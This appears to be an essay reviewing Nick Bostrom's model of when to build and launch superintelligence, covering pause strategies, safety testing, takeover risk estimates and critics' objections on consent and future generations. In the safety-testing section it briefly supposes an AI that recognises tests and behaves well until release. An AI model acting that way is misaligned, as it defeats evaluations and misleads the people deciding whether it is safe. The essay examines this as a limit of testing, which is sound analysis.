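Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that people past 70 still value life, but it leaves open whether they would value it as much after 700 years.

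### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom's later models separate the years before AGI is ready from any pause between that point and its release. He expects safety research to progress much faster during the pause, because researchers can then study the system itself, test how it fails and use it to help with their work. After a few very productive weeks or months, he expects progress to slow over the following years as they run out of easy problems.

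Bostrom therefore recommends moving quickly towards AGI and pausing before full deployment, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years. Sometimes it is also best to speed up development before the pause. In one example, AGI would take five years by default, but the best launch date, including the pause, is 1.3 years away.

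As a simpler illustration of what the strategy depends on, suppose the risk starts at 50%, falls by 10% a year before AGI is ready, and halves every year afterwards.

| Schedule | Time until launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Five years to AGI, then a one-year pause | 6 years | 15% |
| One year to AGI, then a two-year pause | 3 years | 11% |
| Five years to AGI, no pause | 5 years | 30% |
| One year to AGI, no pause | 1 year | 45% |

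Hurrying to AGI and then pausing for two years gets people a safer system in half the time. But if competition prevents the pause, hurrying raises the risk from 30% to 45%. Bostrom says that any leading developer is only a few months ahead, which leaves little room for a voluntary pause.

The strategy also assumes that a finished AGI is fairly safe while researchers study it. In Gan's scenario, AI systems at the end of a full-speed takeoff are so dangerous that a month at that level of danger would carry about a 70% risk of catastrophe. If that is even roughly right, developers need to stop well before AGI is finished. Bostrom recognises a milder version of this problem. He thinks nearly finished AGI might make the world more dangerous, for example by spreading the ability to make biological weapons, and treats this as a reason to keep the pause short.

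Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that developers should probably slow down now, so that they have the security and management to brake later. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. That is a much higher risk than most people would accept, but well below Bostrom's 97%, and a takeover might not kill everyone. Christiano and Bostrom agree that the ability to pause at the critical moment is valuable, but disagree about whether people should first slow down to acquire it.

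Bostrom's last model adds safety tests, so people can launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than fix a launch date in advance. In the model, a system with a 20% risk of causing catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time. Suppose a new system is equally likely to carry a 5% risk or an 80% risk, for an average risk of 42.5%. That average falls to 18% after the system passes one test and to 8% after it passes two.

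Testing works only if dangerous systems fail more often than safe ones. An AI that recognised the tests and behaved well until its release would pass them all, and its makers would grow more confident for no good reason. Bostrom raises a different difficulty, that decision-makers must be willing and able to act on a bad result.

### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Work may move to less cautious companies or countries. An exemption for national security could push the work into military programmes, which are more secretive and more focused on destruction. Hardware and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends.

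*Agreements Have a Clock (2026)* models a related problem with an international pause. At the start, the rival would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, but after both sides obey the agreement for two years, it would need less than six. Each side can therefore have more to fear from cheating as the pause goes on, even if the pause seemed safe at first.

A temporary pause could also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who keeps thinking "not yet". The decision-makers might always be people with decades left to live, who would gain from another delay, because younger people would replace them as they grew old.

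Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to pause and use some of its lead to work on safety, because the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer but carries more risk of bureaucracy and military control. A strictly enforced global ban might avoid secret military projects, but it carries the greatest risk of never ending. He suggests that the United States and China might instead suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors confirm that their biggest data centres are idle.

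His list is one-sided, as he partly admits when he adds that even a failed campaign for a pause might bring more money and attention to safety. He also gives no probabilities, so the list can't show that a pause would usually backfire. But it does show that the best date in a model may not be achievable in practice.

### A bargain that kills 97% of people

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model can also stand for the share of people who would die. One reader of the paper used this to object that a treatment certain to kill 97% of humanity and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years would count as an improvement under the simple model, because it would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. Almost everyone would find such a treatment monstrous.

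Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable, and that his later models include some of what it leaves out. He added that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, even if average life expectancy is the same. The lottery would also leave the survivors vastly better off than the dead, and some people object to such inequality in itself.

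The reader answered that the later models have the same problem at lower risks. For instance, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, launching at the best time in the basic model still has a 32% chance of killing everyone. For anyone who cares even a little about future generations, the gamble may be worse than the lottery, because the lottery's survivors could have children and rebuild.

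Bostrom gives good reasons in his reply to treat the two cases differently, but none of them makes the gamble acceptable. The reader is right that an average doesn't show who would agree to take part.

### Children, consent and the survival of humanity

In surgery, the patient decides whether to accept the risk, but Olle Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom doesn't mention consent at all. Häggström wouldn't require everyone on Earth to agree, since that would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority should. He suspects that most ordinary people, if asked, would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000.

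Other critics argue that the model leaves out much of what people alive today want, including good lives for their children and the continuation of humanity. Because existing people have these wishes, a model can include them without counting the interests of future people.

Bostrom considers love for relatives. Grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while younger people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents, and he thinks the two roughly cancel out. He would analyze the wish for humanity to survive separately, under the impersonal view. That seems misplaced, because a person can want humanity to outlive them without accepting any theory about the interests of people who don't exist yet.

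The wish is easy to add. Suppose each person values humanity's survival as much as *w* extra years of their own life, and that humanity survives if nobody builds superintelligence. Launching is then better when

*x* < 1 − (40 + *w*)/(1,400 + *w*).

If *w* is 40, the limit falls only from 97% to 94%. If *w* is 1,400, meaning that people value humanity's survival as much as their whole new lifespan, it falls to 49%. Caring about humanity's survival has a larger effect when life-years are discounted at 3%. People who value it as much as the rest of their present lives would then lower their limit from 44% to 28%.

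Another reader suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they could then wait about 20 years instead of 9.4, which would lower the risk at launch from 19% to 6%. In the basic model, a modest concern for humanity's future therefore changes the best launch date much more than it changes whether to launch at all.

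Critics also complained that Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely people are to live much longer without superintelligence. He agrees that this could matter a lot. If medicine cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, about as many people would die during a 50-year wait as would die in less than ten years at today's death rates. He replies that progress against ageing has been slow, though less advanced AI might speed it up. An estimate would have helped, because the likelihood of longer lives affects how long it makes sense to wait.

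Some readers pointed out that death is not the worst outcome. If a failed launch left people in conditions bad enough to cancel out the value of 1,400 good years, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 49%. Bostrom notes that misaligned AI might instead leave many people alive, which would raise the acceptable risk. If everyone survived a failure and lived as long as they would have without AI, people now alive would lose nothing by trying. The asymmetry would then not hold for them, and even a 100% chance of misalignment would be tolerable.

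### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He sets aside future generations, the moral status of AIs, aliens and the possibility that we live in a simulation. In reply to critics, he said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may deserve a place in a more complicated moral outlook. He also thinks governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live.

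Häggström had expected a defence of this kind and calls it a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under attack. He holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this half of the analysis first, and dreads policymakers taking it literally. Bostrom states in the title and abstract that he considers only existing people. But in his conclusion he calls surgery the "appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, without adding that the analogy depends on that restriction.

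### The call for a ban

Yudkowsky and Soares reach the opposite conclusion in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think disaster is almost certain and want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. But they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, and suggest creating genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity handle it safely.

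Bostrom replies that if nobody builds advanced AI, everyone dies too. When he repeated this to *Wired*, his interviewer objected that no more people would be born after an AI catastrophe. According to Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, Bostrom answered that this had concerned him greatly, but that the paper was about what would be best for people who already exist.

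Even on that question, a ban is sometimes the best choice in his model. With a starting risk of 99%, the best wait in the basic model is 16 years if the risk falls by 10% a year and 35 years if it falls by 1%. If the risk doesn't fall, people should never launch, because they would live an average of 14 more years if they launched and 40 if they didn't.
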